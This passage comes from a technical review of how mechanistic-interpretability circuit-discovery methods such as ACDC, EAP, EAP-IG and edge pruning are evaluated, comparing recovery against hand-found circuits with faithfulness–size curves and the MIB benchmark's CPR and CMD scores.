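A recovery score is only as reliable as the reference circuit. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as groups of heads and the connections between groups. To turn this into edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next and added all the connections to the MLP layers. This produced 1,041 edges from 26 heads, and nobody had tested most of those edges individually. The resulting circuit has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same data, and a KL divergence of 0.44.

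Other researchers convert the same descriptions into different sets of edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* counts 963 edges for IOI, 235 for Greater-Than and 24 for Docstring, while Conmy and colleagues count 1,041, 262 and 37. An edge can therefore be correct under one conversion and a mistake under the other.

The Docstring reference is the least convincing of the three. The researchers who described that circuit had no software for testing individual edges, so Conmy and colleagues rebuilt it from their description and ran it:

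| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Reference | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The reference circuit has only 37 edges and favours a wrong answer. ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely resembles it, so it scores well on recovery but performs just as badly on the task. The 98-edge and 258-edge circuits are much more faithful, but at least 61 and 221 of their edges, respectively, count as false positives. A high recovery score on this task therefore partly reflects omitting the same edges as the reference.

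ACDC also found head 1.0, which was missing from the eight heads in the original evaluation. The original researchers later added it because it improved performance. Head 1.0 would have counted as a mistake if ACDC had been scored against the original eight heads, even though it was a correct discovery.

Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones. Syed and colleagues add that recovery can't be measured on a task that nobody has yet worked out by hand.

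### Why overlap does not imply faithfulness

Recovery would be a flawed measure even with a perfect reference, because it counts all edges equally when a model depends on some more than others. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the IOI reference had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from the measured effect of patching each edge. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the patching-based circuit than EAP-IG's did, even though only EAP-IG's was faithful. EAP's circuit probably failed because it lacked a single edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. Leaving out that edge barely changes the overlap but stops the circuit from working.

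They found the same weakness when they ran circuits on tasks other than their own. Across pairs of tasks, the overlap between two circuits' nodes correlated strongly (0.86) with how well one circuit performed the other's task, but most of that correlation comes from pairs with very low or very high overlap. In the middle range, the circuits for naming a country from its capital and naming a category from an example ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Their overlap measure is symmetric, so it can't predict both results.

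Circuits with low overlap can also share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC on a task that involves copying a repeated sequence of tokens, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. The circuits had different edges, but the edges specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In the four largest of five models, the edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

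*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports overlap and behavioural recovery separately because the two need not agree. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues compared the nodes in edge pruning's circuits with those in hand-found circuits. Edge pruning's area under the curve was slightly higher than ACDC's on IOI and slightly lower on Greater-Than, but its circuits were considerably more faithful on both tasks.

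### Programs with a known circuit

Researchers can avoid unreliable reference circuits by using Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformers. The program determines the weights, so they know which edges the computation uses. Conmy and colleagues used two such programs. One outputs the proportion of x's so far in a list and has a circuit of 10 edges, and the other reverses a list and has a circuit of 15.

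With interchange ablation, ACDC did poorly on both circuits, with areas of 0.679 and 0.200. With zero ablation, it recovered both perfectly at any threshold above 0. Interchange ablation can't detect a component that produces the same output on the original and corrupted inputs, because swapping one output for the other changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted inputs, because otherwise they recovered none of the components that depend only on position.

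On IOI with KL divergence, zero ablation lowered ACDC's area under the curve from 0.869 to 0.539, so it is not the better choice in general. A perfect score on a compiled program is therefore weak evidence about which settings to use on a language model.

Edge pruning also recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation. But Bhaskar and colleagues had difficulty setting the size penalty for the list-reversing program, which they trained on for 6,000 steps, compared with 720 for the other. Researchers can check their settings on a compiled program by comparing the result with the known circuit, but they can't do this on a language model.

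Compiled programs this small also lack the redundancy that makes circuits in real models hard to recover. To test how methods handle redundancy, Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which an MLP computes a logical OR of two heads. ACDC found only one of the two heads, as one-at-a-time pruning did in the earlier OR example. Subnetwork probing found one head and several unnecessary connections, and HISP found neither head. Later benchmarks such as InterpBench train somewhat more realistic models to implement known circuits.

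### Building and reading a faithfulness–size curve

Comparing methods by faithfulness, unlike comparing them by recovery, requires no reference circuit. The researcher runs each method at many settings, measures the faithfulness of each resulting circuit, and plots it against the number of edges. Hanna and colleagues, for example, tested circuits of 30 to 100 edges in steps of 10, then up to 1,000 in steps of 100, and up to 2,000 if none was yet faithful.

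Two methods can be compared at the same size, to see which is more faithful, or at the same faithfulness, to see which needs fewer edges. With a good method, faithfulness improves quickly as edges are added, a standard that Wu and colleagues justify by the principle of minimality. Their own method, CEAP, did not consistently beat EAP-IG by this standard, but its circuits overlapped more with one another.

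A faithfulness of 0.5 means different things on different tasks. Hanna and colleagues use the ratio from earlier, in which 0 is the model's score on the corrupted input and 1 is its score on the clean one. For subject–verb agreement, the score is the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of those that don't. GPT-2 small averages 0.16 on clean inputs and −0.16 on corrupted ones, where the subject's number has changed. A circuit with no preference scores 0, which is halfway between the two, so its faithfulness is 0.5. For IOI, the corrupted score is 0.03, so a circuit with no preference has a faithfulness of about 0.

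The curve can also fall below zero. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), several circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges did worse than the fully corrupted model. The researchers compared EAP-IG with EAP-GP, another variant of EAP, on IOI and Greater-Than, using both a normally trained model and an adversarially trained one. EAP-IG had the better curve in every case, whether they took the top k edges or used a greedy selection that keeps the circuit connected. Greedy selection improved both methods but helped EAP-IG more on IOI, so a comparison of two scoring methods can depend partly on the selection rule they share.

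### ACDC on induction

Conmy and colleagues plotted an early set of these curves in 2023. They used the induction task, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, the next token after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" is "ley". The model had two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLP layers, and its graph had 305 edges. They used 40 passages of 300 tokens each and measured KL divergence only where a token pair repeated.

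Above 20 edges, every circuit on the frontier came from ACDC. Conmy and colleagues describe this as a slight advantage over subnetwork probing and HISP, and part of it may come from measuring circuit size in edges. The other two methods select nodes, so their circuits include every edge between the selected nodes. ACDC can drop those edges individually, which makes its circuits smaller by that measure.

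### EAP-IG against EAP

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 small. They also tested a third method, which ranks edges by the measured effect of patching each one. EAP and EAP-IG both estimate this effect.

| Task | EAP and EAP-IG | Measured patching effects |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Both level off near 0.6 | Quickly above 0.8 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Both exceed 0.8 | Ahead up to 500 edges |
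| Greater-Than | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits | No clear lead |
| Country from its capital | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 at every size | No clear lead |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG far ahead | Avoids EAP's failure |
| Category from an example | EAP-IG with KL divergence fully faithful at 2,000 edges; EAP about halfway | Never as high as EAP-IG with KL divergence |

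EAP-IG's curve was at least as good as EAP's on every task. On IOI, EAP-IG fell short of measured effects only when it used logit difference, not KL divergence.

The last column shows that inaccurate scores are only one source of error. Using measured effects removes that source, but it clearly gave the best circuits only on IOI and, in smaller circuits, on gender bias. On the category task, EAP-IG's approximate scores eventually gave the more faithful circuit. Even exact measurements share the weakness noted earlier for EAP, because researchers take them with the rest of the model intact.

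Hanna and colleagues also tried a simpler method that averages just the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs. EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. Much of EAP-IG's advantage over EAP may therefore come from taking the gradient somewhere other than the clean input, and less from following the path between the two inputs.

In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, which are 13 and 24 times larger than GPT-2 small, EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two visibly differed, though EAP no longer failed completely on subject–verb agreement. These tests used only 100 examples per task and didn't include very small circuits.

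### Edge pruning against ACDC and EAP

Bhaskar and colleagues compared edge pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small. They split each dataset into training, validation and test examples. They write that earlier researchers had evaluated circuits on the same examples used to discover them, although Conmy and colleagues did use held-out data for their induction curves. For IOI with 30 sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues used 200 examples for discovery and 36,084 for testing.

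Separate test data are especially important for a method that learns masks. Edge pruning adjusts more than 32,000 masks to fit a few hundred examples, so it could keep edges that happen to help with particular names. A circuit like that would look faithful on the training examples and fail on new ones.

At a sparsity of 96.6%, or about 1,100 edges, the three methods had these KL divergences on IOI:

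| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Suppose the full model is certain of the right name. A circuit that chooses at random between the two names gives the right one a probability of 50%, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.69. A KL divergence of 0.25 corresponds to a probability of 78%, 0.92 to 40%, and 3.47 to 3%. By this measure, ACDC and EAP both do worse than choosing at random.

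EAP was by far the fastest of the three methods on small datasets, but its circuits didn't improve with more data. With 100,000 examples, edge pruning was faster than EAP and found more faithful circuits.

Edge pruning and ACDC rank in the same order when compared at equal faithfulness. On IOI, edge pruning's circuit at 98.8% sparsity was as faithful as ACDC's at 96.8%. Edge pruning's circuit had about 390 edges, while ACDC's had about 1,040, or 2.65 times as many.

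On two simpler tasks, IOI with a single sentence template and choosing between "he" and "she", the methods performed nearly equally except at high sparsity, where edge pruning was slightly better. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing or scoring edges one at a time is accurate enough for tasks this simple. On Greater-Than, edge pruning was again clearly better than the other methods, and EAP performed better than ACDC in very small circuits.

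The choice of metric puts EAP at a disadvantage, because ACDC and edge pruning both minimise KL divergence, which EAP can't use. But edge pruning also had the best task scores on all four tasks, so the metric doesn't explain its whole lead. A more important limitation is that Bhaskar and colleagues did not test EAP-IG, which can use KL divergence.

These results also reverse the ranking of ACDC and EAP by recovery, at least on IOI. EAP had the larger area on average in 2023, but at 96.6% sparsity its IOI circuits were much less faithful than ACDC's. *MechRL* compares ACDC with EAP-IG on ten behaviours, looking for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of them, but needed many more runs of the model than EAP-IG, whose circuits varied widely in size. On at least one behaviour, ACDC did not reach 0.9 at any threshold.

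Two runs of edge pruning can find quite different circuits that are about equally small and faithful. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the search with 12 random seeds on three tasks. Sparsity and KL divergence hardly changed, but two circuits for the same task typically shared only 50–70% of their combined edges. At least one circuit in each pair would therefore get an imperfect recovery score, even though both are about equally faithful.

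### Edge pruning in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using prompts with written instructions and another using prompts with three worked examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy | Full model's accuracy | Same answer as the full model |
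|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82.00% | 90.00% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

The first circuit has 0.03% of the model's 3.87 million edges, which is coincidentally the same number of edges as in the IOI reference. Its accuracy is within three points of the full model's, but it gives a different answer on one expression in ten. Accuracy alone would overstate the circuit's faithfulness, because the circuit and the model each get some expressions right that the other gets wrong.

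The circuit for prompts with instructions and the circuit for prompts with worked examples share 653 edges, 1,700 times as many as expected by chance. With only those edges, the model answered correctly 72.5% of the time when given instructions and 68.25% when given worked examples. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

The experiment shows that edge pruning works at this scale, but not that it works better than other methods, because Bhaskar and colleagues ran no others on CodeLlama. The circuit was also hard to interpret despite its high sparsity. They interpreted only a small part of it, a pair of heads that seem to combine an operator with the values on either side, and left the rest for future work.

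### How much a small difference means

As noted earlier, the more faithful of two circuits of the same size can perform worse on held-out data. To find out how often this happens, the researchers in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* ranked pairs of circuits by KL divergence and then checked on new prompts which one gave the model's answer more often. (For Greater-Than, they counted correct completions instead.)

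Across EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-learning method, the worse circuit had the lower KL divergence in 13.2–24.4% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable because the two scores measure different things. If two names are almost equally likely, a small change in probability can change the answer, while a much larger change elsewhere may not. The published IOI circuit agrees with the model on 99% of test prompts in this study, even though Conmy and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.44 for their version.

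The researchers also made pairs by swapping edges or heads in the published circuits. When the circuit with the lower KL divergence under interchange ablation was the wrong choice, the loss averaged between 1.2 and 4.0 percentage points on the four language-model tasks, so incorrect rankings usually involved two similar circuits. A gap like the one between 0.25 and 0.92 is unlikely to produce this kind of error. But the difference between 0.188 and 0.190 that Gu and colleagues reported for two versions of edge pruning is far too small to show which circuit better reproduces the model's answers.

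### Networks with reset weights

A search over thousands of edges might find a faithful circuit even if the model has no mechanism for the task. Choosing which parts of a network to keep is a form of training, and some random networks contain parts that happen to do a task. Conmy and colleagues tested for this with "reset networks".

They shuffled the weights within each attention layer and the bias terms in each MLP layer. This destroys the model's abilities but keeps general properties such as the average size of the activations. They then ran each discovery method on the reset network and measured the KL divergence between its circuits and the trained model. A low value would mean the method had assembled the behaviour from a network that doesn't have it.

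All the methods reached a much lower KL divergence on the trained network than on the reset network, so they detect something that training put there. But HISP and subnetwork probing also lowered it on the reset network when they used zero ablation, and subnetwork probing still did so to some extent with interchange ablation. Conmy and colleagues take this as evidence that these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

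The result is relevant to edge pruning because that method also learns masks by gradient descent, and learns far more of them than subnetwork probing does. Bhaskar and colleagues report no test on reset networks. They do test on held-out data, which rules out a circuit that works only on the training examples. However, a circuit could still generalise without reflecting how the full model does the task.

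### Random edges as a baseline

A simpler control compares the circuit with randomly chosen edges. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) used it for circuits in models that rate texts from 1 to 5. They studied five models on five tasks, using a version of EAP that scores edges separately at each token position. Starting from the corrupted run, they restored the highest-scoring edges to their clean values and measured how much of the change in the average rating this recovered.

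In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the full model's performance. Random edges recovered almost nothing in any combination. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuit for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing needed 50 edges. The circuit for judging grammar recovered 95% with 100 of the roughly 1.46 million candidate edges in the model's graph for that task.

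The four exceptions had differently shaped curves. The two for Gemma-3-12B stayed near zero up to 200 edges. Of the two for Llama-3.1-8B, one climbed slowly and the other rose to about 0.40 and then fell, so adding edges beyond that peak made the circuit less faithful.

Feldhus and colleagues recovered the full effect on one task in Gemma-3-27B with five edges, but their test is more lenient than Hanna and colleagues' procedure. They insert clean values directly, so an edge near the output can carry the finished answer even if every earlier edge is still corrupted. Hanna and colleagues' procedure requires clean information to travel from the input through the circuit. The five edges therefore show where the model passes on its answer but don't explain how it computes that answer.

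Random edges are also an easy baseline to beat. Most of the more than a million edges have almost no effect, so a random 200 will rarely include any that matter. The result shows that an arbitrary small set of edges isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a method chose the best ones.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a harder control. The researchers removed the 20 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest and compared the damage with that from removing 20 edges ranked between 21st and 200th. They tried consecutive groups from that range and 100 random samples. Removing the top 20 did the most damage in every model. Because EAP-IG had ranked the alternatives as fairly important too, this is better evidence that the order at the top of the list is meaningful, but it doesn't show that each of the 20 edges is needed.

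Bhaskar and colleagues removed edges one at a time, first from the circuit and then from the full model. On all four GPT-2 tasks, the edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Removing some other edges had no effect on the model but slightly changed the circuit's output, possibly because the circuit lacks the model's backup components. They advise researchers to check any finding from a circuit against the full model.

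## Whether one circuit size or one score can represent a method

Many of the comparisons so far use a single number, such as the KL divergence at 96.6% sparsity or the number of edges needed for a faithfulness of 0.9. Each of these is one point on a faithfulness–size curve. The choice of point doesn't affect which method wins if one method's curve is better at every size, but it does if the curves cross.

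### Two curves that cross

Suppose that two methods return these circuits for a task in GPT-2 small:

| Edges kept | Share of the model's edges | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 325 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 650 | 2% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,625 | 5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 3,249 | 10% | 0.87 | 0.97 |

At 1% of the edges, A is ahead by 0.25. At 2% the methods tie, and at 5% B is ahead by 0.09. If a paper reported only one circuit size, the choice between 1% and 5% would determine which method looked better.

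Comparing the methods at a fixed faithfulness instead of a fixed size has the same problem. To reach 0.75, A needs 325 edges and B needs nearly 600. To reach 0.90, B needs about 1,400 edges, and A doesn't reach that level even with 3,249. The frontier contains circuits from both methods, so A is the better choice for finding a small circuit and B for finding a highly faithful one.

### How researchers pick one point

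Someone who wants to study a circuit rather than compare methods still has to choose one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and had no hand-found circuit to use as a target. The researchers tried 11 values of the threshold τ between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, each about 2.5 times the next, and measured each circuit's size and KL divergence on validation data. They then kept only the thresholds whose circuits were on the frontier.

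The frontier alone is no basis for choosing among its points. The researchers picked one threshold for each model, using a criterion specific to that model. They also checked that ablating the chosen circuit made the full model get every answer wrong.

| Model | Edges in the full model | Chosen τ | Edges kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% | 0.28 |
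| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% | 0.50 |

The researchers conclude that circuits become sparser as models grow. But the choice of threshold could explain the difference in sparsity between the 410M and 1.4B models, which each have 80,581 edges. The 1.4B model's threshold is one step higher, and its circuit is less faithful. Moving one step changed circuit sizes by a factor of two to three, so at the 410M model's threshold, the 1.4B model would probably have kept 5–8% of its edges, more than the 410M model's 4.3%.

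The choice of threshold mattered much less for the paper's main question, whether a circuit found on one kind of input works on another. Moving the threshold one step changed the measure of this by at most 5.5 percentage points. The researchers also chose each threshold on a mixed control sample and used it for every kind of input, so they could not have tuned it to make two kinds look different.

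The same paper compares ACDC with EAP-IG at matched circuit sizes. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy and ACDC's recovered 79–99%. The researchers point out that taking the top k edges can leave disconnected pieces that don't work together. But they chose the sizes from ACDC's frontier, and a comparison at one size can't show whether EAP-IG would have matched ACDC with twice as many edges.

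### One threshold, many circuits

Fixing the method and threshold doesn't determine a single circuit size and score, because the circuit also depends on the prompts. For the copying task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* drew tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control mixture of all four. It drew three samples for each condition and ran ACDC on every sample in every model, which gave 75 circuits.

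In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different samples of the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands. Most of the difference between a "rare-token circuit" and a "common-token circuit" would therefore also appear between two samples of rare tokens. Overlap was higher in smaller models, reaching 79.5% within a band and 76.3% between bands in Pythia-70M. The gap between within-band and between-band overlap was small in every model but larger than chance would explain.

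At the same threshold, ACDC also kept more of Pythia-1.4B's edges for the rarest band (3.2%, or about 2,600) than for the most common (2.5%, or about 2,000). Circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, while circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rare ones. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to size rather than specialisation, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

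Most of the edges that varied between samples were selected in only one condition. Of these single-condition edges, 1–2% recurred in all three samples, compared with 57–82% of the edges selected in every condition. Edges specific to one condition also help with the others. Adding them to the edges shared by every condition raised accuracy on the other conditions by an average of 81–97% as much as on the condition they came from.

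Finding no difference is informative only if the test can detect differences when they exist. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablation confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

A single circuit is therefore a poor summary of what a method finds. Keeping only the edges that ACDC selected in most samples raised accuracy by about five percentage points, so combining repeated runs can also produce a better circuit than a single run.

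### Scoring the whole curve

MIB, the 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, scores the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so it doesn't have to choose one size. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), and the benchmark uses only the pairings of model and task in which the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

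Entrants supply circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model. The full model is the tenth point, with a faithfulness of exactly 1. Let f(C_k) be the faithfulness ratio of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges. The two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where k runs from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, and lower is better.

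CPR and CMD correspond to the two goals that Mueller and colleagues distinguish. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help performance, and CMD for finding all the components that affect it. The two scores can rank a set of curves differently only when some circuit scores above the full model, because otherwise they add up to a constant. A series of circuits that matched the model exactly at every size would have a perfect CMD of 0 but a CPR of about 1, well below that of many methods on the leaderboard.

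### How much each size counts

Since MIB measures the curve at only ten sizes, it has to approximate the areas. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule) gives each size a weight equal to half the distance between its two neighbours:

w_i = (k_{i+1} − k_{i−1}) / 2

The weight of the 50% circuit is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. The smallest and largest sizes have only one neighbour, so their weights are half the distance to that neighbour. CPR is the weighted sum of the faithfulness values, and CMD is the weighted sum of their distances from 1.

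Arad and colleagues call the calculation a Riemann sum, which could mean several rules, but the published score for random edges matches the trapezoidal rule. MIB's random baseline for IOI in GPT-2 small has a CMD of 0.75. If random edges recover nothing at sizes up to 50% of the model, the trapezoidal rule gives a CMD of 0.749, the total weight of the nine smaller sizes. The CMD would be 0.999 if each value applied up to the next larger size, and 0.499 if it applied down to the next smaller size.

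The table shows the weights as shares of the total, along with the weights the same rule would give on a logarithmic axis. The last two columns give the faithfulness of two imaginary methods, C and D, which differ only at circuit sizes of 1% or less.

| Size | Edges in GPT-2 small | Weight | Weight on a log axis | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0 |
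| 0.2% | 65 | 0.2% | 11.7% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1% | 325 | 0.75% | 10.0% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2% | 650 | 2% | 11.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 1,625 | 4% | 11.7% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 6,498 | 20% | 11.7% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 16,246 | 40% | 11.7% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 32,491 | 25% | 5.0% | 1 | 1 |

The three largest sizes account for 85% of the weight, and the four smallest account for 1.4% combined. The full model adds nothing to CMD and 0.25 to every method's CPR, so differences between methods come mainly from the 20% and 50% circuits. These have 6,498 and 16,246 edges, which is too many to read in practice. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1–2% of the edges, and the edge pruning circuit for CodeLlama-13B contained 0.03%, less than the smallest size in the benchmark.

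Method C has a CMD of 0.045 and method D has a CMD of 0.056, which is nearly a tie given that random edges score about 0.75. Yet C finds a fairly faithful circuit with 32 edges, while D finds nothing with 325. If D's 50% circuit had a faithfulness of 0.99 instead of 0.96, D's CMD would fall to 0.044, better than C's. D would then rank first because of a 0.03 improvement in a circuit too large to read, despite failing completely at every size small enough to read.

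The best published CMD scores are low enough for this to matter. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's performance with up to 1% of the edges, but matched the model perfectly at every larger size, would have a CMD of 0.014. That rounds to 0.01, the best score for IOI in Qwen-2.5. If the circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges, the CMD would be 0.034, which rounds to 0.03, EAP-IG's score on GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's small circuits may well be much better than that, but we can't tell from its CMD.

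A logarithmic axis would raise the share of the four smallest sizes from 1.4% to 38%. Divided by the length of the axis, C's score would be 0.13 and D's would be 0.44. But the logarithmic version depends heavily on where the axis starts. Adding a circuit with 0.01% of the edges, which is about three edges in GPT-2 small, would increase the share of circuits with up to 1% of the edges from 38% to 54%. It would change almost nothing on the ordinary axis. Neither weighting is neutral, so choosing one for a benchmark requires deciding which sizes matter to its users.

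### What the benchmark found

Eight methods from three teams entered the circuit part of the 2025 competition. The organisers evaluated them on private test data, which for IOI contained names and objects absent from the public data. These are some of the IOI results. The CPR scores for random edges come from a later paper by Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

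| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| IPE (scores whole paths) | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Arad and colleagues highlight Nikankin and colleagues' edge selection for its CMD scores and Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid ensemble for its CPR scores. On GPT-2 small, all five real methods score 0.02 or 0.03 on CMD but range from 1.20 to 2.43 on CPR.

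A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits overshoot the full model by a wide margin. The full model contributes 0.25 of that score, and the nine smaller circuits have a weighted average faithfulness of about 2.9, so they favor the right name almost three times as strongly as the model does. On Gemma-2, Nikankin and colleagues measured a CPR of 5.62 for ordinary greedy selection on the public test data, which implies an average of about 7. Circuits like these may contain the components that help with the task, but they are not faithful in the sense of behaving like the model.

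CPR and CMD evaluate different circuits. Nikankin and colleagues explain that MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR, which leaves the harmful edges until last, and by absolute score for CMD. One method's results on the two metrics can therefore differ widely. On Qwen-2.5, EAP's CMD of 0.15 is far better than random, but its CPR of 0.26 is slightly worse than random. This is probably because EAP gives some helpful edges negative scores, which matters little when edges are ranked by absolute score but moves those edges to the end of the ranking when the sign counts.

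When Nikankin and colleagues filtered out edges with unstable scores, CPR on Qwen-2.5's IOI validation data improved from 2.26 to 2.62, but CMD worsened from 0.025 to 0.285. They therefore used the filter only for CPR, and a different combination of settings for CMD.

CPR and CMD also rank the baselines differently. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, a version of EAP-IG that scores nodes instead of edges has the highest CPR of any method, 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the edge version. But its CMD of 0.33, compared with 0.14 for the edge version, places it behind every version of EAP in the comparison.

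A method that does well on one model can also do poorly on another. IPE ties for the best CMD on GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scores 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, not far from the random baseline. Its average of about 0.30 is close to neither value. The entry by Nikankin and colleagues does well on most model-task pairings, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 is 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. That task has only 110 training examples and 50 private test examples, so chance may account for part of the gap.

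The choice of test data can matter more than the choice of method. On IOI in GPT-2 small, greedy selection from EAP-IG scores had a CPR of 2.93 on the validation data and 2.49 on the public test data. Nikankin and colleagues' method improved the public test score by 0.016, much less than the 0.44 difference between the two datasets. The method also lowered CMD on the public test data from 0.0308 to 0.0294. Changing the faithfulness of the 50% circuit by 0.0035 would have the same effect on CMD.

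### Later results with one score

Papers published since the competition have used the two scores selectively or found that they disagree. Edin and colleagues address a form of redundancy within attention, where a head attends to two positions that carry the same information. Suppressing one position shifts attention to the other, so the output barely changes. Standard gradients therefore give both positions scores near zero, just as a leave-one-out test does with the two chains in the OR model. Their method, GIM, estimates the effect of suppressing several positions together by changing how gradients pass through the attention and normalisation layers.

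GIM has an average CPR of 2.13 across the benchmark and EAP-IG has 1.56, but their CMD scores are similar. Edin and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, which affects CPR but not CMD. However, they call GIM more faithful than other methods based on CPR alone, and a higher CPR in this range generally means that the circuits overshoot the model by more.

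*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports only CMD, and only for Llama-3.1. It presents its gradient method, RelP, as the best attribution method on MIB. RelP has the lowest or joint lowest CMD on three of the five tasks, but its average CMD is 0.08, the same as plain EAP's.

In its main experiments, that paper plotted faithfulness and completeness against the number of units in the circuit, for several ways of dividing Llama-3.1 into units. Circuits made of neurons inside the MLP layers were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the layers' outputs, and with RelP they came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. The curves show this difference in size, but it would hardly change a CMD score. If one method matched the model from 0.01% of the edges upwards, and another recovered nothing below 1% and matched the model from there,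 their CMDs would differ by 0.0065.

### A model with a known circuit

MIB also tests methods on the InterpBench models, whose circuits are known. A higher score means the method identifies the known circuit better.

| Method | InterpBench |
|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.71 |
| EAP, interchange ablation | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |

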